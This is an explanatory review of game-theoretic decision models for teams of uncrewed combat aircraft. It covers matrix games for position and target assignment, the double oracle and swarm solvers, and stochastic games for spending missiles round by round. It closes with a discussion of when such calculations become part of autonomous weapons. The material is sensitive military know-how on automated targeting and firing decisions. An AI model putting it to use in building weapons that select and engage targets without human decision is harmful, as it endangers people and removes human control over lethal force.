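# Game-theoretic decision models for cooperative air combat by uncrewed aircraft, and what they mean for autonomous weapons

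## Air combat as a game between two teams

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. Air combat fits that description because a left turn can be good or fatal depending on what the other pilot does in the same few seconds. Mathematicians have treated one vehicle's pursuit of another as a game since the early 1950s. Many researchers now apply the same ideas to uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs), and above all to uncrewed combat aerial vehicles (UCAVs), which carry weapons. Air forces intend to fly them in groups. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme plans for more than a thousand autonomous drones to accompany crewed fighters, as Pierron and Lahire (2026) report in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, usually in simulation).

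### The decisions in a team fight

In a fight between two groups of aircraft, each side makes roughly five decisions. It decides how hard to search for the other side, since an aircraft that transmits to search becomes easier to find. It chooses its altitude, direction of approach and spacing. It assigns targets so that two aircraft do not use their missiles on one opponent while another is left untargeted. It decides whether to fire or wait for a better shot that may never come. Then it decides whether to evade return fire or leave. The order can vary, because a side that loses track of its opponent has to search again.

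*Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015) describes the ideal as getting into position undetected, attacking, and escaping before anyone else can respond. Many of the great aces of the Second World War avoided turning fights for this reason. A turning fight took all of a pilot's attention, leaving none to watch for other opponents.

Distance changes which of the five decisions matters most. In a fight within visual range (WVR), the opponents can see each other and manoeuvre decides the result. In a fight beyond visual range (BVR), they find each other by radar and shoot with long-range missiles. Stillion compiled a database of over 1,450 claimed air-to-air victories since 1965 and found that engagement distances grew steadily. Missiles replaced guns, and BVR missiles came to account for most modern engagements. Aircrew now rely more on their displays and on information from friendly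 aircraft than on what they can see through the canopy. But Stillion notes that the United States has not fought a comparable power in the air since 1945. How two equal, modern forces would fight at long range is therefore partly conjecture.

For a modeller, a WVR fight is mostly a problem of geometry in which both sides steer continuously. A BVR fight depends more on a few major decisions made with poor information. A small example is enough to introduce the mathematics of these decisions.

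### A game small enough to solve by hand

In *Game Theory in Defence Applications* (Ho, Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2022), a game has two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff for each player at every outcome. A strategy is a complete plan for how to play, and a payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player.

Suppose Blue wants to get past Red and can attack high or low. Red can defend high or low but not both, and each side must choose before it learns the other's choice. Blue's payoff is its chance of success, and the numbers are made up.

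| | Red defends high | Red defends low |
|---|---|---|
| Blue attacks high | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Blue attacks low | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Each side's gain is an equal loss for the other, which makes the game zero-sum. Red's payoff is Blue's with the sign reversed, so a single payoff table is enough for both players.

If Blue always attacks high, Red learns to defend high and Blue succeeds 0.2 of the time. Always attacking low works out no better. Blue's way out is a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with set probabilities. Let Blue attack high with probability *p*. Its chance of success is then

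- 0.2*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 − 0.4*p* if Red defends high,
- 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p* if Red defends low.

Blue has to assume that Red will pick whichever of these is lower. The first falls as *p* increases and the second rises, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal. Setting 0.6 − 0.4*p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p* gives *p* = 0.4 and a chance of success of 0.44.

Red's calculation works the same way. If Red defends high with probability *q*, a high attack succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.6*q* and a low one with probability 0.2 + 0.4*q*. Red wants to make the larger of these as small as possible, which happens at *q* = 0.6, where both equal 0.44.

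These two mixes form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. When Red defends high 60% of the time, Blue gets 0.44 whether it goes high or low, so it can't gain by switching. This payoff of 0.44 is called the value of the game. Every game with finite numbers of players and pure (unrandomised) strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium if players can mix their strategies.

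Blue's best possible result is an undefended high attack, yet Blue attacks high less than half the time because Red also knows the table and guards the high route more often than the low one. The equilibrium strategy gives Blue 0.44 whatever Red does, even if Red knows the probabilities, provided Red cannot see which route Blue has drawn. If Red split its defence evenly, Blue could get 0.5 by attacking high every time, but this would fall to 0.2 once Red noticed and guarded the high route.

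The analysis so far assumes that the payoff table is correct, and practitioners object to that assumption. According to *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026), game theory offers optimal solutions in theory, but real air combat is hard to model precisely and the calculations become heavy. The high/low game illustrates the modelling problem. Suppose the true chance for an undefended low attack is 0.4, but Blue still believes it is 0.6. The correct mix would be to go high with probability 0.25, for a value of 0.35, while Blue's old mix guarantees only 0.32. That is a small loss from a fairly large error, but Blue also believes its overall chance is 0.44, and that might be the more serious mistake if it persuaded Blue to attack.

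### One mind or several

Blue has been a single player up to now. If Blue is four aircraft, the modeler has to define what "Blue chooses" means, and nearly everything else in the model depends on that definition. In *Beyond Visual Range Tactics* (2021), a team of autonomous vehicles tries to attack a valuable asset and a team of interceptors tries to stop it. The game has two adversaries, and its solution gives the steering for every vehicle on both sides. In *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), a model of cooperative combat among several UAVs, each aircraft receives only its own observation and chooses its own action.

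A team can be treated as one player provided that its members want the same thing and can coordinate everything they do. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) relies on identical payoffs when it treats a team as a single player. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) states that, with enough communication, a team can guarantee the same payoff as in the ordinary two-player game. A designer can give uncrewed aircraft a common goal by writing the same payoff into every machine, but coordination needs a communication link that works while an enemy is trying to break it.

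Celli and Gatti's *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) measures the value of communication in games where a team with a shared payoff plays one adversary over several moves. It compares teammates who can talk before and during play, teammates who can only agree on a plan beforehand, and teammates who cannot communicate at all. The team's value never rises as communication is reduced, and two small games in the paper show where the losses come from.

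In one game, the opponent secretly picks one of two options, and two teammates win only if both pick the option the opponent chose. They win a quarter of the time if each tosses its own coin, and half the time if they agree beforehand to follow a single toss. Correlated equilibrium builds on this kind of shared random signal. In the other game, one teammate sees what the opponent picked but cannot act on it, and the other can act but sees nothing. With a working communication link, the team always wins. Without one, it wins half the time, and agreeing on a plan beforehand does not help because neither teammate knows the opponent's choice yet.

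Celli and Gatti proved that the loss from lacking a link during play can grow without limit as games get larger, but in randomly generated games they found that it was extremely small. The proof is probably more relevant to air combat, at least for teams in which one aircraft looks and another shoots. The second small game has the same division of labour, and there is no particular reason for a randomly generated game to have it.

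Cutting the link also makes the game harder to solve. Celli and Gatti's method for teams in constant contact runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the game. In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why the other cases are harder. A team whose members have private information and no link is equivalent to a single player who forgets. When the first aircraft moves, this player knows what that aircraft sees, but has forgotten it by the time the second aircraft moves. Computing an equilibrium for such a player is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Carminati and colleagues convert the game into a larger one with a player who forgets nothing, and this is fast when teammates' private knowledge differs little.

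Pierron and Lahire's survey found that many air-combat studies avoid the problem by assuming perfect or near-perfect communication between teammates. Real links drop out or suffer interference, and formations sometimes stay silent on purpose. A study that assumes a perfect link comes close to modelling a single decision-maker controlling several aircraft, even if the aircraft are described as autonomous teammates.

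### What a player does not know

Incomplete information and partial observability are different. Under incomplete information, a player does not know the opponent's payoffs, type or intentions. For example, Blue may see every Red aircraft but not know whether they intend to fight or to lure Blue away from something. Under partial observability, a player sees only part of the current state of the fight. Blue may know Red's goals but not the position of Red's third aircraft.

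Ho and colleagues retell an old case of incomplete information. A hundred Han horsemen, travelling alone, met a Xiongnu force of thousands. Fleeing would probably have led to a chase and defeat, so they advanced as if they had an army behind them, and the larger force withdrew. The Xiongnu could count the horsemen but could not tell whether they faced a weak opponent or a strong one. A hidden army would also be an unseen part of the game's state, and in practice uncertainty about the opponent's strength and uncertainty about the state often occur together. *Cooperative maneuver decision making for multi-UAV air combat* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to air combat, in a game that runs over time and where the opponents' information is uncertain.

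*DRG-MAPPO* represents a team in which each aircraft sees only part of the fight as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for such problems. The model includes a set of *N* cooperating aircraft, the possible states of the whole fight, the actions open to each aircraft, and the observations each might receive. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the actions taken. An observation rule determines each aircraft's partial view of the true state. Aircraft *i* collects a reward *R<sub>i</sub>* at each step *t*, and the aim is to maximise the expected sum of γ<sup>*t*</sup>*R<sub>i</sub>*, where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

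The enemy is not in that list. The *N* aircraft are all on one side, so the transition rule has to cover the enemy's actions as well as chance. This is a big simplification, because in the high/low game Red changes its defence when Blue changes its attack, and a fixed transition rule cannot represent an opponent who does that.

Other models make the opposite simplification and let every aircraft see everything. Pierron and Lahire found this in many earlier learning studies. It speeds up training but removes the uncertainty of a real engagement. Better sensor models would help, but military radar performance is usually classified, which limits how realistic open research can be.

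### Where the models came from

The earliest models had one vehicle on each side, so there was no need to specify whether a team had one decision-maker or several. Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, in 1948, and sketched the basic theory of differential games in a paper of November 1951, "Games of pursuit". In these games, players steer continuously instead of making separate moves. Until 1965 his work circulated only inside RAND, according to *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*. In his best-known example, the driver of a fast car that turns badly tries to run down a slower pedestrian who can dodge at once. Merz (1971) examined this game in a Stanford report, *The Homicidal Chauffeur*. Falco and Cohen (1972), in *Strategy Synthesis in Aerial Dogfight Game Models*, applied an early form of reinforcement learning to two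 very simple one-on-one dogfights.

*An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program* (Burgin, Fogel and Phelps, 1975) describes a more practical approach from NASA, a program that flew one of the two aircraft in a simulator. It fitted a curve to the opponent's recent path and extended it to estimate where the opponent would be. It then calculated where several trial manoeuvres would put its own aircraft, scored each one and flew the best. The program beat experienced fighter pilots in most engagements without solving a game, since it assumed the opponent would continue along the curve. *Game theory for automated maneuvering during air-to-air combat* (Austin, Carbone, Falco and colleagues, 1990) is closer to the high/low example. It builds a game matrix for two low-flying aircraft over hilly ground, with scores based on predicted orientation, range, speed and clearance from the terrain.

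### When a calculation becomes part of a weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The definition depends on what the weapon does, however simple or sophisticated its software. A weapon that follows a crude rule, such as attacking anything that crosses a certain line, could meet it without using game theory.

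An equilibrium calculation becomes part of an autonomous weapon system only when its output is an assignment of targets and the aircraft carries out that assignment, including the release of weapons, without a person deciding in between. The solution to the high/low game is a pair of probabilities that can be worked out by hand. A staff officer might use them to plan an exercise, or a pilot might see them on a display and ignore them. Even a UCAV that made the random draw itself and flew the chosen route would have selected a height, not a target. NASA's program chose manoeuvres faster than any person could have approved them, but it was only an opponent in a simulator.

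## Choosing positions and targets in a single move: matrix games

The high/low game has no targets and gives Blue only two positions. *Cooperative Occupancy Decision Making of Multi-UAV in Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adds targets and many more positions but keeps the payoff table. Two formations of UAVs meet at long range, and each decides where its aircraft will go and then which opponent each aircraft will confront. Each formation wants as much advantage as possible with as little exposure as possible. The game is a zero-sum matrix in which each row is a complete plan for Blue, each column is a complete plan for Red, and each cell holds Blue's payoff for that pair of plans.

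### Cubes, then targets

An aircraft can be at any point in the airspace, so a matrix that listed every position would have infinitely many rows. Ma and colleagues avoid this by dividing the airspace into cubes and treating each cube as one position. Smaller cubes describe a formation more exactly but add rows.

Positions and targets belong in the same plan because the value of facing an opponent depends on where both aircraft are. Hefei University of Technology's *Matrix game method and system for UAV formation cooperative target allocation* (2020), a patent by several of the same researchers, criticises earlier methods for ignoring this. But a plan with fixed targets cannot react to where Red actually goes, and including plans that vary the targets for every arrangement of Red's aircraft would make the matrix far larger.

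Once the matrix exists, solving it takes the same reasoning as the high/low game. Let *a<sub>ij</sub>* be Blue's payoff when Blue uses plan *i* and Red uses plan *j*. Blue looks for probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>* that make a number *v* as large as possible, subject to

- Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>a<sub>ij</sub>* ≥ *v* for every Red plan *j*,
- Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* = 1, with no *p<sub>i</sub>* below zero.

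The first condition guarantees Blue at least *v* whatever Red does. This is a linear program, a problem of maximising one quantity under straight-line constraints, and standard software solves it. For the high/low game, the answer is again 0.44.

In *Air combat decision-making of multiple UCAVs based on constraint strategy games*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) restrict the strategies that the players may use. They argue that good decisions require more than the geometry of a fight, because much of the relevant information is time-sensitive. Their algorithm combines linear programming with linear inequalities, and they illustrate it with one example.

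In the high/low game, a restriction on Red can raise the payoff Blue can guarantee. Suppose Blue learns that, for the next few minutes, Red can defend high with a probability of at most 0.5. Attacking high every time was a gamble before, but it now guarantees Blue 0.5 instead of 0.44 for as long as the information is up to date.

### Where the payoffs come from

The payoff in the high/low game was a chance of success. Nobody has a table of such chances for every arrangement of two formations, so modellers calculate scores instead. According to Ho and colleagues, Ma's payoffs come from formulas for height and distance that account for the weapons' minimum and maximum ranges.

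Other models score angle, distance and speed. In *Research on Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cluster Collaborative Countermeasures* (2023), the score of one aircraft against one opponent is

*S* = *w<sub>A</sub>A* + *w<sub>D</sub>D* + *w<sub>V</sub>V*,

where *A*, *D* and *V* are the scores for angle, distance and speed, and the three weights add up to 1. The team's payoff is the average of *S* over all pairs of opposing aircraft.

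Here is a made-up choice for one aircraft, between a tight turn that gains angle and a wide turn that keeps speed.

| | Angle | Distance | Speed | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight turn | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Wide turn | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The best turn depends on the weights, which the designers choose long before any fight. Game theory doesn't determine which weights are right.

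Ho and colleagues summarise a warning on this point from Hamilton, who wrote a guide to game theory in air warfare. Wrong values lead to wrong strategies and can make it hard to understand afterwards why the strategy was wrong. The review's example is the early US strategy in Vietnam, which aimed to neutralise as many Viet Cong soldiers as possible, although the North Vietnamese leadership placed little value on its infantry.

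Averaging over pairs also leaves teammates with nothing to coordinate. Blue 1's manoeuvre changes only the pairs that include Blue 1, so its best manoeuvre against a given Red plan is the same whatever Blue 2 does. *Research on Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cluster Collaborative Countermeasures* later partly corrects this by multiplying the whole team's payoff by 1, 0.9 or 0.8, depending on how clearly that payoff exceeds the enemy's.

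In *Tactical Coordination-Based Decision Making for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize models that split a two-against-one fight into two duels, because each aircraft then tries to improve its own position and neither would act as a lure for the other.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Multicriteria game approach to air-to-air combat tactical decisions for multiple UAVs*, try to avoid weights. They argue that a single total loses information, and that a player can hardly know what weights its opponent uses. Their payoff is a list of eight numbers, which score speed, angle, altitude and distance once for the player's own advantage and once for the enemy's threat. The method produces a set of equilibria, however, so a further rule has to pick one. That rule brings somebody's preferences back in, although later and more visibly than weights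 would.

### Payoffs from evidence theory

Researchers at Beihang University in Beijing build the payoffs with Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of combining evidence that leaves room for ignorance. Each piece of evidence divides a total belief of 1 between "effective", "ineffective" and "don't know". Suppose the distance to an opponent gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the angle gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The rule multiplies every entry in the first list by every entry in the second:

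- effective: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57,
- ineffective: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.14,
- don't know: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

The remaining 0.23 belongs to contradictory pairs, where one piece of evidence points to "effective" and the other to "ineffective". The rule discards these pairs and rescales the rest to add up to 1, giving about 0.74, 0.18 and 0.08.

"Don't know" has fallen from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.08, and it falls further with each new piece of evidence. This is reasonable if the pieces are independent, but distance and angle often come from the same sensor, which makes the result overconfident.

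*Hybrid Game Theory and D-S Evidence Approach* (2009) applies the idea to air combat. As Ho and colleagues describe the scenario, an unmanned fighter-bomber accompanied by two UCAVs tries to reach a ground target that other UCAVs defend. The Beihang researchers put each side's payoffs in a matrix, then turn the two matrices into an optimisation problem for MATLAB's standard linear-programming function. In general, a linear program is guaranteed to find an equilibrium only if one side's gain is the other's loss, so whether this step works depends on how the two matrices relate.

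A related model shows how a payoff formula can remove the game altogether. In 2008 Yao, Li and Chen, in *Mission Decision-Making Method of Multi-Aircraft Cooperatively Attacking Multi-Target*, used evidence theory for four UCAVs attacking ground defences. They defined the attackers' payoff as

(attackers' "effective" ÷ attackers' "ineffective") × (defenders' "ineffective" ÷ defenders' "effective").

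The first factor depends only on the attackers' plan and the second only on the defenders'. The attackers should therefore choose the plan with the largest first factor, whatever the defenders do. As expected, the attackers' fourth plan has the highest payoff in all six columns of the published matrix. Yao and colleagues correctly report that plan as part of a Nash equilibrium, but each side could have found its equilibrium plan without considering the other's.

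### How fast the matrix grows

If each aircraft chooses only a target, and can choose any opposing aircraft, then with *n* aircraft on each side, a side has *n<sup>n</sup>* possible assignments. The matrix has *n<sup>2n</sup>* cells.

| Aircraft on each side | Assignments for one side | Cells in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 6 | 46,656 | 2,176,782,336 |
| 8 | 16,777,216 | about 281 trillion |

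A computer can solve the four-aircraft game easily. Just storing the eight-aircraft matrix, at eight bytes a cell, would take more than 2,000 terabytes.

Choosing positions as well as targets multiplies the number of plans. With 20 cubes to choose from, and aircraft allowed to share a cube, four aircraft have 160,000 arrangements. Combined with the 256 target assignments, that makes nearly 41 million plans, more than eight aircraft have when choosing only targets. Manoeuvres also multiply the count. *Research on Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cluster Collaborative Countermeasures* gives each aircraft seven (hold course, speed up, slow down, turn left, turn right, climb or dive), which makes 49 combinations for two aircraft and 2,401 for four.

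### Shortcuts and what they give up

The simplest shortcut is to consider only a few sensible plans. Yao and colleagues listed 12 of the 256 ways to assign four aircraft to four targets, along with six plans for the defenders. An equilibrium of that small game is also an equilibrium of the full game only if neither side could do better with a plan outside the list.

The double oracle algorithm, which Ma and colleagues take as their starting point, first solves a small game with a few plans for each side. It then searches each side's full set of plans for the best reply to the opponent's current mix of plans, adds these replies to the matrix and solves the game again. It stops when neither side has a reply that improves its payoff. The small game's equilibrium is then also an equilibrium of the full game.

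Suppose Blue has a third option in the high/low game, waiting, with a payoff of 0.3 whatever Red does. The algorithm starts with Blue attacking high and Red defending high. Blue's best reply is to attack low, and Red's best reply to that is to defend low, so both are added to the matrix. The matrix now has the four cells of the original table, and Blue's equilibrium payoff is 0.44. Waiting would give Blue only 0.3 against Red's mix, so the algorithm stops without adding it. The matrix would still have four cells if Blue had ten thousand such poor options.

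Finding the best reply still takes a lot of computation. For eight aircraft, it may mean searching 16.8 million assignments in every round, and positions add many more. Ma and colleagues replace the full search with neighbourhood search, which starts from one plan, makes small changes and keeps those that help. In their simulations the combination, DO-NS, was faster than the plain double oracle and found better solutions. A plain double oracle is exact if it runs to the end, so it presumably ran out of time on the larger games.

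Neighbourhood search can stop before it finds the best assignment. Suppose Blue 1 faces Red A and Blue 2 faces Red B, for a payoff of 0.5. Swapping their targets would raise the payoff to 0.7, but changing only one aircraft's target leaves a Red aircraft unopposed and lowers the payoff to 0.4. A search that changes one aircraft at a time therefore stays at 0.5. The double oracle then stops too early, because it ends when the search finds no better reply, even if one exists.

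Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A game theoretic model and a double oracle algorithm*, measured this loss on a general problem of assigning weapons to targets, in which each unit has a probability of destroying an opponent and a probability of interfering with it. With three units on each side, an exact solver took 115.55 seconds and DO-NS took 0.03 seconds, but the DO-NS solution was about 17% worse. Over all the cases DO-NS could solve, the average gap to the best solution found was 7.42%.

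Neighbourhood search sometimes does far worse in a single step than the averages suggest. In one case, with four units on one side and five on the other, the best reply to a fixed defence was worth 89.24, but neighbourhood search found one worth only 22.29. A newer rule, which builds a reply piece by piece, found one worth 78.61. It is also much faster on large problems, taking 1.84 seconds with 40 units on one side, compared with 602.91 for DO-NS.

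For any pair of mixed strategies, a program can calculate how much each side would gain by switching to its best single plan. The two gains add up to zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium, so swarm methods search for one by reducing that sum towards zero. In particle swarm optimisation, many candidate solutions move through the space of possible strategies, each drawn towards the best point it has visited and the best point any of them has visited. *Research on Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cluster Collaborative Countermeasures* uses this method, but notes that the classic version tends to settle too early and lacks precision. The remaining sum shows how far the answer is from equilibrium, which is an advantage over neighbourhood search. But calculating the sum requires the whole matrix, so the method does not reduce the matrix's size.

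*Multiple UAVs target allocation via stochastic dominant learning* applies a similar search, modelled on homing pigeons, to a payoff matrix built from scores for distance, angle, speed, radar and missiles.

*Cooperative Decision-Making of UAVs Within-Visual-Range* (2026), by researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology and another Chinese university, presents a two-step method for close fights, where a short list of standard manoeuvres is too crude. The first step uses a matrix to pick a manoeuvre from a library, with a Kalman filter (a standard way of estimating motion from noisy measurements) to improve accuracy. The second step refines that choice with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. The researchers developed the method for one aircraft against one and extended it to two against two, with teammates exchanging information.

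In simulation, the method locked onto the enemy significantly faster than a single-step method, and its cooperative version did better than aircraft that did not cooperate. However, the refined manoeuvre is usually not one of the rows in the matrix, so any guarantee the matrix provided against a clever opponent may not apply to it.

### Is it fast enough?

Liu and colleagues object that the constraint strategy game, like game methods in general, needs too much computation for real-time use in an intense fight, especially with many aircraft. Jiang and colleagues object more mildly that existing methods for games with several payoffs take a few seconds or longer to find good solutions.

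The 2026 figures from Ma and colleagues weaken this objection for small formations. Their shortcuts solved every case with up to seven units on a side in under a second, although with the losses described above. Choosing a position and a target at long range can probably wait a second or two, but a close fight may need a new manoeuvre several times a second. Liu and colleagues report less than 0.02 seconds per decision for their close-fight method, which uses 25 hand-written rules and a swarm search and doesn't solve a game.

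### What the models assume

Yao and colleagues are unusually explicit about what each side knows. In their model, the team knows the position and identity of every enemy target, the strategies available to the enemy and the payoffs the enemy attaches to them. Because the enemy is powerful, they assume it knows at least as much about the team. They have both sides move simultaneously because each is trying to act first.

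If Red's weights differ from Blue's in a zero-sum game, Blue will predict Red's behaviour wrongly but still get at least *v* by its own scoring, because that guarantee comes from Blue's own payoffs. In a game with two separate matrices, Blue's equilibrium strategy can depend on Red's payoffs, and Blue has no such guarantee if it gets those payoffs wrong. The evidence-theory models and *Research on Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cluster Collaborative Countermeasures* use two matrices, and the latter also lets the scores vary within ranges to allow for errors in the information.

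A row of the matrix is a plan for the whole team, so these models also treat each team as a single decision-maker. A person or a system has to choose the row and tell each aircraft its part. If the solution is a mixed strategy, all the aircraft must act on the same random draw, like the teammates in Celli and Gatti's coin-toss game. Yao and colleagues assume a data link that shares what each aircraft detects. *Research on Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cluster Collaborative Countermeasures* assumes that information is complete, accurate and transmitted without delay.

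The scores are also proxies for real outcomes, and most of the tests do not check how well the scores match those outcomes. Ma and colleagues compared one solver with another, which shows how well each solves the matrix but not whether the matrix describes a fight. *Research on Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cluster Collaborative Countermeasures* simulated a fight with two aircraft on each side. The side using the new method started at a poor angle and finished with what the paper calls an absolute advantage. However, this was a single run that ignored the aircraft's flight characteristics, and it measured the advantage with the same kind of score that the winning side was maximising.

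Liu and colleagues instead measured the win rate, which their rule-based method raised by about 18% over a method based on differential games. A win in their simulations meant keeping the enemy inside the missile's attack zone for long enough, and did not require a missile to hit its target.

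## Fights over several moves, with the enemy's intentions unknown

A matrix game ends once both sides have chosen, but a real fight usually goes on because a missile misses or an aircraft leaves. Each side then has to choose again with fewer missiles and perhaps a better idea of what the other side wants. Some models divide the fight into rounds, and others let the aircraft steer continuously. In both kinds, the modeller has to work out how favourable a situation is for each side before the fight is over.

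### Spending missiles round by round

*A Stochastic Game-Based Approach for Multiple Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat* (Ha, Chae and Choi, 2018), from the South Korean university KAIST, models a long-range fight between two teams of aircraft as a stochastic game. In each round, the teams simultaneously decide how many missiles to allocate to each opposing aircraft, and a smaller game within the round determines when to fire them. The model extends the researchers' 2015 conference paper, *A stochastic game-theoretic approach for analysis of multiple cooperative air combat*.

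A stochastic game consists of states, players, the players' actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and payoffs. *Parallel Algorithm for Approximating Nash Equilibrium in Multiplayer Stochastic Games* (2019) writes these as (*Q*, *N*, *A*, *P*, *r*). The state has to contain everything about the present that affects the future. In a missile fight, that includes at least how many aircraft each side has left and how many missiles they carry. It makes no difference whether Blue has one missile left because it fired the rest or because it took off with only one.

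Ha and colleagues solve their game by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end. In a made-up example, one Blue aircraft with two missiles faces one enemy aircraft. Each missile hits with probability 0.5. If the enemy survives the first round, it shoots Blue down before the second with probability 0.4. Blue can fire both missiles now, or fire one and keep the other in case the first misses.

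If Blue reaches the last round with one missile and the enemy still alive, its chance of a kill is 0.5. Just after the first missile misses, Blue has a 0.6 chance of surviving to fire the second, so its chance of a kill is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Firing one missile in the first round therefore gives an overall chance of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, while firing both gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

If only this kill matters, Blue should fire both missiles at once. Firing one at a time saves a missile only when the first one hits, which is half the time. The average number fired falls by more than that, from 2 to 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3, because in 20% of cases the enemy shoots Blue down with the second missile still on board. If a spare missile is worth *c* kills, firing one at a time is worth 0.65 + 0.5*c*, which is better than the 0.75 from firing both when *c* is above 0.2.

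Backward calculation also gives *c*. Suppose a second enemy arrives once the first is gone, and Blue gets one shot at it if it has a missile left. The spare missile is then worth 0.5 of a kill. Firing one at a time gives 0.9 kills on average and firing both gives 0.75, so the prospect of a second enemy changes Blue's best first shot from two missiles to one. But firing one is riskier for Blue, because the enemy shoots it down between the rounds 20% of the time, compared with 10% if Blue fires both. A commander who valued the aircraft at more than one and a half kills would still fire both.

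The enemy in this example follows a fixed rule, so Blue is solving a decision problem and not yet a game. Now let Red choose in the first round between pressing its attack as before and evading. Evading halves the chance that a missile fired in that round hits, but Red gives up its return shot and cannot evade again. With only the first enemy present, Blue's chance of a kill is:

| | Red presses | Red evades |
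|---|---|---|
| Blue fires both | 0.75 | 0.4375 |
| Blue fires one, then the other | 0.65 | 0.625 |

Red does better by evading whichever option Blue picks, and Blue's best reply is to fire one missile. These two choices form a Nash equilibrium with a value of 0.625. Blue should fire both missiles only if it thinks the probability that Red will press is above about 0.65.

The two numbers in the bottom row already include the value of a second shot. A stochastic game has a table like this for every state *s*, and the value of the state is

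*V*(*s*) = val [ *r*(*s*, *a*, *b*) + Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*) *V*(*s′*) ].

Here *a* and *b* are Blue's and Red's choices, *r* is the payoff earned in the round, *P* is the chance of moving to state *s′*, and "val" is the value of the resulting matrix game. Ha and colleagues find that value with a linear program, as in the single-move games. Missiles can't be reused, so the algorithm can start with the states in which neither side has any left and work up to states with more missiles.

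### Making the game smaller

The number of states and choices grows quickly, and Ha and colleagues use the symmetry of the fight to reduce the choices. For example, when four aircraft each fire one missile at any of four opponents, there are 256 possible assignments. If only the number of missiles sent to each opponent matters, and not who fires them, 35 remain. If the four opponents are also identical, 5 remain, with the missiles split 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 or 1+1+1+1 among them.

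The saving shrinks when the aircraft differ. With two opponents of one type and two of another, there are 14 distinct ways to spread the four missiles. Position also makes aircraft different, since an opponent about to fire is not interchangeable with one that has just turned away. A model that counts aircraft and missiles but doesn't record where the aircraft are is faster partly because it ignores differences in position.

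### When to fire

The KAIST model's inner game, about when to fire, belongs to an older line of work. In a classic duel, Blue and Red approach each other with one missile each, and each side's chance of hitting rises as they get closer. A side that fires and misses has lost, because the other can now come close enough to be sure of hitting. Let *p* be Blue's chance of hitting at some moment and *q* be Red's. If Blue fires first at that moment, it wins with probability *p*, and if Red fires first, Blue wins with probability 1 − *q*. Waiting stops helping when *p* = 1 − *q*, so both sides want to fire when the two chances add up to 1. Two equal sides fire when each has a chance of 0.5. If Red is always twice as accurate as Blue, they fire when Blue's chance of hitting is one-third and Red's is two-thirds, and Blue's chance of winning is also one-third.

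The duel assumes that each side sees the other fire and knows the other's accuracy. *Game Optimal Support Time of a Medium Range Air-to-Air Missile*, by Karelahti, Virtanen and Raivio, studies a related one-on-one fight in which an aircraft can keep sending its missile information about the target after launch. The game determines how long it does so. Each side's payoff is a weighted sum of its chances of hitting and surviving, so someone again has to choose the weights.

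Much earlier, *A medium range air combat game solution by a pilot advisory system* (Shinar, Siegel and Gold, 1989) described a program that used elements of a differential game's solution to advise a pilot when to fire and when to begin evading. The program could guarantee survival if the pilot wanted that, but in most situations it maximised the probability of victory at an accepted level of risk. The pilot was free to disregard its advice. Ha and colleagues put "autonomous" in brackets when they describe their aircraft, and the mathematics is the same whether a person or a machine carries out the solution.

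### What the round-by-round models found

The 2015 KAIST paper used equilibrium strategies to analyse how aircraft speed and the way teammates cooperate affect the fight. The 2018 paper added case studies with aircraft of unequal capability, and allowed for missiles that manoeuvre cooperatively and for a long-range fight that turns into a close one. Ha and colleagues conclude from the case studies that the formulation is valid and the solution method effective. Like the tests of matrix-game solvers, these case studies can show that the method solves the game, but not that the game resembles a real fight.

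*Stochastic game approach to air operations* (McEneaney, Fitzpatrick and Lauko, 2004) had already used a stochastic game to decide which surface-to-air missile sites a force should engage, if any, and with what series of flights. It covers both a commander who knows the full state and one who has only measurements of it.

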